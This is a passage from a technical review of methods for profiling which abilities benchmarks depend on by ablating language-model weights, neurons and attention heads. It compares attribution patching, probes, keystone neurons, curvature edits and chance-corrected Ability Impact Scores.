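Kim and colleagues could easily add a subtraction step to their procedure, because they already have ten datasets to compare. For each ability, they could discard the weights that also rank high for most of the other nine. Since all ten datasets are multiple choice, this would remove weights that only handle the format. It would also remove weights that several abilities share. For example, mathematics problems require reading, so if the subtraction discarded every weight involved in reading, only the weights distinctive to mathematics would remain. Abilities as similar as analogical and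 inductive reasoning might be left with very few weights. The resulting profile would show which benchmarks depend on the distinctive part of each ability. This is a narrower question than the one Kim and colleagues ask, but ablation can give a clearer answer to it.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, the usual way to use the minimal pairs described earlier, compares the model's activations on two inputs, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It estimates the result of a more laborious experiment called activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on one sum, replaces a single activation with its value from the other sum, and measures how much the answer changes. If changing one neuron's activation shifts the model's answer from 101 toward 102, that neuron helps to determine the answer.

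Activation patching requires a separate run for every neuron or head. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $a$ is the activation for one input, $a + \delta$ is the activation for the other, and $M$ is a measure of the answer, such as the log-probability of 102, then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The estimate is the gradient times the difference between a neuron's activations on two real inputs, so a neuron that behaves identically for both gets a score of exactly zero. Gradient times weight relies on the same straight-line approximation, but it always estimates the effect of removing the weight.

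The linear approximation can also be wrong for attention. If an attention head gives 99.9% of its attention to one token, a slight change to its inputs makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing those inputs entirely could shift its attention to another token. *AtP* (2024) finds that attribution patching misses many important components this way and proposes recalculating the attention exactly instead of estimating it.

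Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on a third, which tested factual knowledge. In GPT-2, a small older model, the attention head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by estimated effect. Most of the error arises in the layers after the component, so correcting for the component's own curvature doesn't help. Zhang and Wang instead calculate the curvature of the whole remaining network in several small steps. This cut the error on one Llama task from 20% to 4%, but on the factual task only from 53% to 49%.

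Errors of this size matter a great deal when naming the five heads behind a behavior, but less when zeroing a large group of components, since a component that falls from 7th to 27th place would still be in the group. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 heads that activation patching identified. But its accuracy varies by model, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects in one robot-control model. So it is worth checking a sample of the estimates against activation patching each time.

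### Attention heads sorted by cognitive function

Another approach is to look for components whose activity predicts what kind of thinking a question requires. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma and colleagues did this for the attention heads of six Llama, Qwen and Yi models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using their 3,402 labeled subquestions. Each model answered the subquestions, and another model picked out the five most meaningful tokens in each answer. The team averaged each head's output over those tokens, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these averages which of the eight functions a subquestion involved. The probe was right on 75% to 85% of the subquestions it had not seen, depending on the model.

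To score a head for mathematics, for example, the team multiplied the head's output by the gradient of the probe's "mathematics" output. This method resembles attribution patching, except that it uses the gradient of the probe's prediction instead of the language model's answer. A head therefore gets a high score if its activity helps the probe classify a question as mathematical, though the head might only respond to the word "discount" and do no arithmetic.

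The evidence therefore has to come from disabling the heads. The team multiplied the output of the highest-scoring heads by 0.001, which practically switches them off, and did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The team then counted how many answers stayed close in wording or meaning to the model's original answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

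| Function | Heads identified | Answers unaffected, random heads disabled | Answers unaffected, identified heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from the text | 118 | 85% | 8% |
| Knowledge recall | 105 | 84% | 38% |
| Semantic understanding | 60 | 98% | 75% |
| Syntactic understanding | 81 | 66% | 40% |
| Mathematical calculation | 59 | 83% | 66% |
| Inference | 139 | 70% | 53% |
| Logical reasoning | 142 | 55% | 5% |
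| Decision-making | 124 | 91% | 5% |

The identified heads clearly matter more than random ones in this model, and the same holds for most functions in the other five. One exception is mathematics in Llama-3.2-3B, where disabling the identified heads left 80% of the answers to mathematics subquestions unaffected, compared with 70% for random heads, so the search had found heads that mattered less than average. The team gives no error bars, and some samples are small. All its decision-making percentages are multiples of 1/22, which suggests it tested only 22 subquestions.

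It is less clear that the heads are specific to their functions. The team disabled retrieval heads during tests of knowledge recall, and recall heads during tests of retrieval. In Qwen3-8B, the two sets were well separated. Disabling the recall heads left 30% of the recall answers unaffected, while disabling the retrieval heads left 58% unaffected, slightly more than disabling random heads did. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the retrieval heads left only 33% of the recall answers unaffected, compared with 38% for the recall heads. By a second measure, based on the similarity of the texts, disabling the recall heads did more damage. On this evidence, someone who used the Llama retrieval heads to profile a benchmark could mistake a need for stored knowledge for a need to search the text.

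Disabling the mathematics heads also lowered accuracy on an ordinary benchmark. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to 38% and Qwen3-8B from 94% to 34%. The team suggests that the models had memorized the answers to some of the problems they still solved, and that others needed no real calculation. It reports no random control for this test, so general damage could account for part of the drop.

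Overlapping groups of researchers have since extended the method to models that process images as well as text, and fixed some of its weaknesses. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, trained a separate probe for every head and function, disabled the top 10% of heads and repeated each test five times. In nearly all cases, the effect differed from that of disabling random heads by a statistically significant amount. They also found that a single head can serve several functions. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, allowed each subquestion to have more than one label and tested models with up to 90 billion parameters. For spatial perception, the identified heads mattered less in the largest model, where disabling them left 68% of the answers unaffected, compared with 82% for random heads. In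 an 11-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figures were 41% and 70%.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a search that finds important attention heads by measuring the effect of disabling them, so it doesn't need gradients or a probe. The search disables chosen groups of heads and works out from a small number of test scores which individual heads were responsible. This resembles testing pooled blood samples to find the few people who are infected, and it works because only a few heads matter much for any one task. Switching off as few as five of the heads it found could reduce performance on the relevant benchmark by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks.

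### How the methods compare

The table compares the four scoring methods. The figures for data and cost come from the studies described above.

| Method | Components it scores | Data needed | Cost | Are general-purpose components filtered out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times weight | Single MLP weights | 2,000 questions for each ability | Fine-tuning on eight A100 chips for about 25 minutes per ability | No |
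| Weight times activation, with subtraction (MathNeuro) | Single weights in MLPs and attention | 500 mathematics problems and 500 examples of other text | Running the model on the examples, without gradients | Yes, if they also rank high for the other text |
| Attribution patching | Neurons, attention heads or whole layers | Pairs of closely matched inputs | Running both inputs, plus one backward pass per pair | Partly, because components that respond identically to both inputs score zero |
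| Gradient of a probe (*Cognitive Mirrors*) | Attention heads | 3,402 subquestions labeled by function | Generating the answers and training the probe, after people have checked the labels | Partly, because heads that behave the same for every function don't help the probe |

Gradient times weight is the easiest of these to apply to ten abilities, because it works with any set of questions and needs no matched pairs or labels for individual steps. However, it is the only one of the four that does nothing to exclude general-purpose components. For profiling, this is worse than imprecise scores, which add some noise, because a general-purpose weight that appears in all ten lists makes every benchmark seem to depend on every ability.

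All four methods are based on the assumption that an ability belongs to particular components, which an experimenter can rank and remove. In *SCALPEL*, Fu (2026) disputes this and treats an ability as a pattern spread across many layers. Fu uses low-rank changes, which adjust a whole table of weights at once in a few coordinated directions, and reports that they can remove one ability while preserving others. If abilities are spread out in this way, the top 1.024% of weights contains only the most concentrated part of an ability, and zeroing those weights would understate how much a benchmark depends on that ability.

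## Disabling the components and what else it disturbs

Once experimenters have listed the components behind an ability, they have to choose values to replace those components' outputs. Every ablation needs a replacement because the model's later calculations use these outputs, and a badly chosen value can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the ability.

### Zero, the average or a paired value

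Weights are usually replaced with zero, since a weight has no average over different texts. Even if the weights that Kim and colleagues zero were concentrated in as few neurons as possible, zeroing them would switch off only about 1% of the neurons. The zeroed weights are more likely scattered, so that many neurons keep working but give slightly wrong outputs.

Disabling a whole neuron means replacing its activation, and there is more choice about which value to substitute. In an invented example, a neuron's activation averages 5.0 over ordinary text, but is 5.8 when the model reads 86 + 15 and 5.2 when it reads 86 + 16. The table shows the effect of each substitute while the model works on 86 + 15.

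| Substitute | New activation | Change | What the ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.8 | Everything the neuron contributes, including what it contributes to all text |
| Average | 5.0 | −0.8 | What the neuron contributes to this sum beyond its usual amount |
| Value on the paired input | 5.2 | −0.6 | What distinguishes this sum from 86 + 16 |

Zero is the riskiest value to set a neuron like this to. During training, the later layers adapted to a contribution of about 5 from it, whatever the text. Setting it to zero gives them an input they never saw in training, and they can fail for that reason alone. Han and colleagues avoided zero in their main experiments because of this problem.

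Replacing a neuron's activation with its average preserves the neuron's constant contribution, but it isn't entirely natural either, since no real text holds thousands of neurons at their averages at once. A replacement value from a paired input is always one the model really produces, but it changes what the accuracy drop means. Putting in the activation for 86 + 16 pushes the model toward 102, so the model loses the signal for the right answer and also gets a signal for a particular wrong one.

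Using paired values also requires a twin for every benchmark question, as well as for the questions used to locate the neurons. Han and colleagues had twins for all 46 of their tasks. ARC, HellaSwag and GSM8K don't come with twins, so anyone profiling them has to write some or use zero or the average instead.

The choice of substitute may matter less than this suggests. Han and colleagues report similar results with all three substitutes, so the large gap they found between damage within a domain and damage across domains doesn't depend on the paired values. But they disabled only 0.1% of the neurons at a time, in models with at least 24 billion parameters. The substitute could matter more for a larger ablation in a smaller model.

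### MLP weights and attention weights

To justify leaving the attention weights unchanged, Kim and colleagues compared their method with one that zeroes the top 1.024% of all weights, including those in attention. They did this for two abilities and two benchmarks, GSM8K and NQ-Open. In NQ-Open, the model answers factual questions in its own words without a source. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy.

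| Ablated ability | Benchmark | Intact model | MLP weights only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual recall | GSM8K | 77.3% | 73.5% | 10.2% |
| Contextual recall | NQ-Open | 17.9% | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Quantitative reasoning | GSM8K | 77.3% | 74.2% | 9.0% |
| Quantitative reasoning | NQ-Open | 17.9% | 13.6% | 1.6% |

Zeroing attention weights as well nearly destroys the model, whichever ability the experimenters target. The team's explanation is that attention connects the tokens of a text, so zeroing its weights makes the model lose track of the context.

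The sample answers to the problem about walking at work fit this explanation. With only MLP weights zeroed, the model misread the problem but did its arithmetic correctly. With attention weights zeroed too, it got the arithmetic wrong, writing that 2,400 divided by 5 is 4,800, before the endless loop began. This is only one problem, though, and the paper doesn't specify which ability the team had ablated.

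The comparison is also slightly biased against attention, because the harsher version removes more weights as well as taking them from different places. About 1% of the whole model is roughly 80 million weights, while the same share of the MLPs alone is 58 million. The model can tolerate some damage to attention, since most of its answers stayed much the same when Ma and colleagues switched off random attention heads.

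Contextual recall means bringing a detail from a passage to the place where the model uses it, and attention moves information between tokens. An ablation restricted to MLPs leaves attention intact, so it probably removes only part of this ability. This would make benchmarks seem to depend on contextual recall less than they do.

The gentler version keeps the model fluent, but the damage may still not be specific to the targeted ability. Ablating contextual recall lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while ablating quantitative reasoning, which should matter more to a mathematics test, lowered it by 3.1 points.

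### A few neurons on which everything depends

Disabling some components ruins a model's performance on everything. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such components by adding random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranking the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the neurons one by one, starting with the highest ranked, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

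In each of 21 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely impair the model. Zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000, and its scores on seven benchmarks, covering subjects from programming to factual knowledge, all fell to zero. Zeroing up to 1,000 random neurons in models of about this size raised perplexity only gradually. Ranking neurons by the size of their gradients didn't find the critical ones either.

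Performance collapses suddenly once all the critical neurons are disabled. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of its three critical neurons disabled, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three. In a small Llama model with four critical neurons, disabling any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, while disabling all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

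Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found similar neurons by a different method. They gave a model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a word problem in Chinese, and picked out neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then zeroed the most active of these until the model failed, and called the resulting set "keystone neurons". They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include parts of attention.

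The team tested the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Kim and colleagues profiled. It has about 1.2 million neurons by this definition, only 90 of which are keystone neurons. The table compares the effects of zeroing those 90 and zeroing other neurons. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, MGSM contains word problems in several languages, and EvalPlus tests programming.

| Neurons disabled | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
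|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| 90 neurons with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% |
| 1,408 random neurons | 70.5% | 47.8% | 80.2% | 53.7% |
| 8,576 random neurons | 57.9% | 22.0% | 48.0% | 32.0% |
| 14,272 random neurons | 49.7% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| 43,136 random neurons | 21.4% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
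| 144,064 random neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Matching the damage from disabling the 90 keystone neurons requires disabling more than 100,000 random ones. Neurons with large weights matter more than random ones but don't explain the collapse. They are still a concern for profiling because the importance score Kim and colleagues use partly measures weight size.

Guessing would give about 25% on MMLU, so the score of zero suggests that the model no longer gives answers in a usable form. If so, the score doesn't measure what the model knows.

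Ji and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from using zero as the replacement value. They replaced the keystone activations with their averages over a response, with their values at the first generated token, and with what random neurons from the same part of the same layer compute. All three substitutes reduced every score to zero. The result for the averages is surprising because keystone neurons have large, steady activations, so their averages should be close to their normal values. The team concludes that the model depends on how these activations vary from token to token.

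Kim and colleagues' ablated models still work, so none of their ten lists can have disabled the whole critical set of keystone neurons. But a list could include some of the weights in these neurons, and the ability whose list had the most of them would then seem important to every benchmark. Excluding these weights would be fairly easy, because five different sets of four prompts identified nearly the same keystone neurons in this model, with an average overlap of 97%.

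Checking that an ablated model still handles ordinary text doesn't rule out this problem. Disabling 126 keystone neurons in another model, Qwen3-8B, raised its perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, yet the model scored zero on all four benchmarks.

### How much to disable

Disabling too little barely changes the model, while disabling too much lowers every score, so the profile no longer shows which abilities a benchmark depends on. It is hard to find an amount in between because general damage affects some benchmarks more than others.

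In the table above, disabling 8,576 random neurons lowers the model's MATH-500 score by more than half but its MMLU score by less than a fifth. This would look like confirmation to someone who thought these were mathematics neurons. The pattern is even stronger in Qwen3-8B, where disabling 126 random neurons lowered the MATH-500 score from 94.2% to 63.8%, while no other score fell by more than two points. A likely reason is that this model writes out long chains of reasoning, and an error at any step can make the answer wrong. Researchers therefore need to compare an accuracy drop on a test like this with the drop from a matched random control on the same test.

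The effect can also jump as more components are disabled. Disabling three of the four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found did almost nothing, but disabling the fourth as well destroyed the model. An ability with backup components could behave the same way, appearing irrelevant when some components are disabled and essential when slightly more are. Testing several amounts would reveal such jumps. Han and colleagues did this and report consistent results.

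An experimenter could disable weights for each ability until accuracy on its diagnostic questions, or on similar questions held back from the search, falls to a fixed level, instead of disabling the same share of weights for every ability. A benchmark's ten scores would then measure the effects of equally severe losses. Kim and colleagues don't report how their ablated models perform on the diagnostic questions, so a reader can't tell how much of each ability they removed.

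### Self-repair

A model can lose a component it normally uses without losing any accuracy, because later layers make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. It is possible because each layer reads the running total of what earlier layers have added. Suppose an attention head in layer 20 normally adds the information that the answer is "Paris". A head in layer 25 can supply the same information but contributes little when that information is already present. If an experimenter disables the head in layer 20, the head in layer 25 reads a different total and supplies the answer instead.

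Some compensation happens without any other component changing its output. Before a transformer turns the final total into a prediction, it rescales the total to a standard size. Removing a large contribution usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains, including any weaker evidence for the same answer.

In both cases, the accuracy drop understates the dependence. The intact model uses the head in layer 20, but its score hardly changes when that head is disabled.

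Self-repair differs from redundancy, in which two components do the same job and neither changes when the other stops. The four critical neurons in the small Llama model could be an example of either. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons partly compensate, but perplexity can't distinguish the two explanations. To identify self-repair, an experimenter has to record what the later components contribute before and after the ablation.

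Kim and colleagues' method probably allows less self-repair than disabling a single attention head, because it can zero weights in any layer, including layers that might otherwise have compensated. But it leaves all the attention heads intact, and these could still partly compensate.

### Deleting directions of low curvature

All the ablations so far target components that respond to a particular set of questions or prompts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a general property of the weights. Its edit was meant to remove text that a model had memorized word for word, but it also harmed some abilities much more than others.

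The components removed are directions in weight space. A direction is a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights, such as raising one weight a little while lowering another. It has high curvature if the loss curves upward sharply as the weights move along it, and low curvature if the loss barely changes.

For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature because small changes to the weights along them can stop the model from reciting it. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so each has low curvature when averaged over a large body of text. Directions that matter for many different texts have high average curvature. Deleting the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and preserve widely used skills.

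The procedure for one table of weights, $W$, is as follows.

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model, recording the inputs to $W$ and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of the inputs, $v_j$, and of the gradients, $u_i$, with their strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$.
3. Estimate the curvature of each pair of directions as $\lambda_i \mu_j$.
4. Keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, here 60%, and delete the others.

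If $S$ is the set of pairs that remain, the new table is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the amount of each pair in the original table.

The team applied this to two of the three MLP weight matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized passages exactly, and afterward it completed 3.4%. The next table shows how its accuracy on other tasks changed, along with the effect of BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method the team used for comparison.

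| Type of task | Test | Intact model | After the curvature edit | After BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Facts from memory | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Facts from a given text | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Facts from a given text | BoolQ | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
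| Arithmetic | Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Logic | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Logic | Logical deduction, five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| Logic | Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% | 45.2% |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 75.1% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Commonsense | WinoGrande | 77.2% | 75.5% | 76.1% |

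The best evidence comes from TriviaQA, because its two versions differ mainly in whether the model gets a relevant article. The edit lowered the score by 13 points without the article and by 4 points with it, so it seems to harm the recall of facts more than the ability to understand and answer questions. It also harmed the recall of rare facts most. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed.

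General damage doesn't easily explain the losses in arithmetic. BalancedSubnet raised the model's perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8 for the curvature edit. On a GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the intact model up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260.

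The evidence that logic improves is weak. The gain on Boolean expressions is about 12 questions out of 250. In the example the team prints, the edited model gets the right answer by wrongly evaluating "False or not True" as true and grouping the expression incorrectly.

It's also unclear why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorized many small sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Small errors also matter more in arithmetic, because a slightly wrong number counts as a complete failure. The team edited only three layers, so a task that depends on other layers could survive regardless of the curvature of its directions.

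The edit is attractive for profiling mainly because the choice of directions doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what counts as a deduction or arithmetic question. The team used memorized passages to choose the layers and the strength of the edit, but no questions about the abilities it later tested. This avoids the problem of diagnostic datasets that share a format. However, the edit places benchmarks on a single scale, according to how well performance holds up when rarely used directions are removed, so it can't provide ten separate scores.

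### Unlearning, built-in modules and steering

Unlearning trains a model to fail at something. BalancedSubnet learns which MLP weights to zero by increasing the loss on examples to forget while keeping the loss low on examples to retain. An experimenter could use deduction questions as the examples to forget, and would then have direct evidence that the model had lost the ability to deduce.

The drawback is that a model can fail the chosen examples without losing the underlying ability. After BalancedSubnet, OLMo-2 often responded to memorized passages by repeating the word "measure". It also did this with some ordinary text. Given "The opposite of up is", it wrote "down" and then repeated "measure". It still completed 60% of a set of famous quotations that weren't among the examples to forget, compared with 16% after the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet did other damage too, including an 18-point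 drop on a test of adjective order. In a benchmark profile, garbled output like this would make the benchmark appear to depend on the ability.

Another approach is to build a model with separate modules for different abilities and remove one of them. Han and colleagues mention Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a model whose modules specialize like networks in the human brain. They say it reasons as well as it would without this specialization. Since the designers decide what each module is for, an experimenter doesn't have to search for the right components. But the specialization still has to be tested, because a module can learn things its designers didn't intend. The results would also apply only to that model, not to the ordinary models whose benchmark scores people want to interpret.

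Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. The experimenter compares activations on text that does and doesn't involve an ability, finds the direction in which they differ, and subtracts some of that direction at each token. It is easy to test many different amounts. But too strong a change produces activations unlike any in training, just as zeroing can, and the safe range may be narrow. When Ji and colleagues multiplied the outputs of keystone neurons in two Qwen models by a constant, even modest increases or decreases caused steep losses, while random neurons tolerated much larger changes.

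## Turning accuracy drops into comparable scores

The same accuracy drop can mean different things on two benchmarks. A model that scores 95% on a test with written answers can lose 10 percentage points and still answer most questions correctly. If a model scores 60% on a two-choice test and loses 10 points, it does no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues therefore convert each drop into an Ability Impact Score (AIS) before putting it in a profile.

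### What the Ability Impact Score measures

Let $P$ be the intact model's accuracy, $P'$ the ablated model's accuracy and $c$ the chance level. The score is

$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{P - P'}{P - c}.$$

The two-choice test above gets 0.10 / (0.60 − 0.50) = 1, and the test with written answers gets 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11. A score of 0 means the ablation did not change accuracy, a score of 1 means accuracy fell to the level expected from guessing, and a negative score means accuracy went up. Kim and colleagues set $c$ at one divided by the number of options, and at 0 for tasks where the model writes the answer.

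The score has a simple interpretation if we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $m$ options. Its accuracy is then

$$P = k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

Since $c = 1/m$, this rearranges to $P - c = k(1-c)$. If the ablated model knows a smaller share $k'$, then $P' - c = k'(1-c)$ in the same way. Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by $P - c$ gives

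$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{(k-k')(1-c)}{k(1-c)} = \frac{k-k'}{k},$$

which is the share of the known answers that the ablation removed. For example, a model that knows 60 answers on a 100-question, four-choice test will guess about 10 of the other 40 correctly and score 70%. If an ablation leaves it knowing 45 answers, it scores 58.75%. The AIS is 11.25 / 45 = 0.25, and the model has indeed lost 15 of its 60 known answers.

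The quantity $k = (P-c)/(1-c)$ is itself a common score, and is an old way to correct exam results for guessing. *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020) relates it to kappa, a family of statistics that subtract the accuracy expected by chance and rescale the rest. *AesTest* (2025), a test of aesthetic judgment, reports it as "chance-normalized accuracy". *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same rescaling to compare models' consistency across tests with different chance levels.

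*MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question because its questions have different numbers of options. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer scores −1/3 with four options or −1 with two. The AIS is the relative fall in corrected accuracy, so it could be calculated from this version of $k$ for a benchmark with mixed formats.

### When the interpretation fails

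Models often know something about a question without knowing the answer, so the AIS can reflect a real loss of partial knowledge rather than a loss of known answers. Suppose a model can always rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the others. Its accuracy is 50%, and the formula gives it the same score as a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest. If an ablation leaves it able to rule out only one option, its accuracy falls to 33% and the AIS is 0.67, even though it never knew any of the answers.

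A damaged model's preference for one answer letter can also distort the score. If A is the right answer to 31% of the questions, a model that always picks A scores 31% without any knowledge. If the intact model scored 70%, the AIS would be 0.39 / 0.45 = 0.87 instead of 1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reserves the term "complete chance correction" for measures that give every random guesser the same score. When every question has $m$ options, subtracting $1/m$ does this only if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters.

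*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) uses a chance level that allows for such habits. If a model gives answer $i$ with frequency $p_i$, and answer $i$ is correct with frequency $q_i$, a guesser with the same habits would score

$$c = \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

The intact and ablated models may need different values of $c$, because ablation can create a new preference. An experimenter can calculate each value from that model's answers and then compare the two corrected accuracies.

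A damaged model may also stop giving usable answers. When Ji and colleagues disabled 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU accuracy fell from 71.3% to zero. The AIS would be 71.3 / 46.3 = 1.54, which is above 1 because accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice tests, an experimenter can avoid this by comparing the model's probabilities for the listed options, which always yields a valid choice. There is no equivalent remedy for GSM8K, so a correct answer in an unreadable format counts as lost ability.

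If the intact model scores below chance, the denominator is negative and the score changes sign. On a four-choice test, a fall from 23% to 20% gives 0.03 / −0.02 = −1.5, which looks like a large improvement.

### Five scores for the same damage

The AIS is one of several reasonable ways to compare drops, and the choice can change which benchmark seems to depend more on an ability. Suppose one ablation lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 85% on a two-choice pronoun test, and from 40% to 33% on a trivia test with written answers. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights lowers accuracy to 87% on the pronoun test and 39% on the trivia test. In the table, $P_r$ is the accuracy after the random ablation.

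| Score | Formula | Pronoun test | Trivia test | Test with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw drop | $P - P'$ | 10 points | 7 points | Pronouns |
| Drop over baseline | $(P-P')/P$ | 0.105 | 0.175 | Trivia |
| AIS | $(P-P')/(P-c)$ | 0.222 | 0.175 | Pronouns |
| Drop beyond a random control, over baseline | $(P_r-P')/P$ | 0.021 | 0.150 | Trivia |
| Change in log-odds | $\ln\frac{P}{1-P} - \ln\frac{P'}{1-P'}$ | 1.21 | 0.30 | Pronouns |

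The scores differ because they measure different things. The raw drop is the loss as a share of all questions, and dividing it by the baseline gives the loss as a share of the answers the model originally got right. The AIS excludes the correct answers the model would get by guessing, which make up more than half of the model's score on the pronoun test. The change in log-odds compares the ratio of right to wrong answers before and after disabling part of the model. It is large for the pronoun test because the error rate triples, from 5% to 15%.

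The fourth score shows that most of the damage on the pronoun test is general, since disabling random weights accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost. The score comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), where it is called "necessity". Li and Subramani look for circuits, the sets of components behind a task, and compare the effect of disabling each circuit with that of disabling a random set with the same number and types of components. The score divides by $P$, so it doesn't correct for guessing. If a model scores 60% on a four-choice test and disabling a circuit reduces it to guessing, necessity can be at most 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58, while on a test with written answers it could reach 1.

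This limit doesn't apply if the damaged model stops choosing letters. Li and Subramani treat the most likely next token in the model's whole vocabulary as its answer, so a model that produces some other word scores zero. The same ablation could therefore get a higher necessity score under their rule than it would if the model had to choose one of the four letters.

For profiling, the best choice is probably to combine the third and fourth scores:

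$$\frac{P_r - P'}{P - c} = \frac{P - P'}{P - c} - \frac{P - P_r}{P - c}.$$

Subtracting the AIS of the random ablation from the AIS of the targeted one gives 0.044 for the pronoun test and 0.150 for trivia. The difference keeps the correction for guessing and removes the effect of general damage, as long as the random ablation is a fair match.

### Scores near the chance level

A model that barely beats guessing knows few answers that ablation could take away, so small changes in accuracy produce very large changes in the AIS. The table shows a drop of two percentage points on a four-choice test. The last two columns show what the AIS would be if the intact model's accuracy were one point lower or higher and the ablated model's stayed the same.

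| Intact accuracy | AIS | Intact accuracy one point lower | Intact accuracy one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 26% | 2.00 | Undefined | 1.50 |

All ten scores for a benchmark are calculated from the same intact-model accuracy, so an error in it shifts them all in the same direction. If the intact model scores slightly too high by luck, all ten abilities appear to matter more, and the benchmark appears to require a wider range of skills than it does. The effect is strongest for hard benchmarks, where models score closest to chance.

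Dividing by $P$ instead of $P - c$ keeps the score from becoming extremely large but doesn't solve the problem. Li and Subramani measured necessity throughout the training of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, and found the results hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of that time. It makes more sense to leave benchmarks with near-chance accuracy out of a profile, or at least to print the accuracies next to the scores.

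### Chance levels in theory and in practice

For some formats, even the theoretical chance level depends on the assumed guessing strategy. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) includes 588 questions about security threats that require a model to select every correct option out of six. A guesser who chooses at random how many options to pick, then picks that many at random, gets 1.7% right, while one who always picks two random options gets 2.9%. This difference hardly affects the AIS unless the model itself scores only a few percent.

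The score of a very simple program can show whether a theoretical chance level is too low. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test on sensor data from industrial robots, reports a baseline that uses no language model and answers numerical questions with linear regression. If such a baseline scores above the theoretical chance level, an AIS calculated from that level counts some very simple prediction as ability.

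The theoretical level can also be far too low when the answer options contain clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Trained model that sees only the options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
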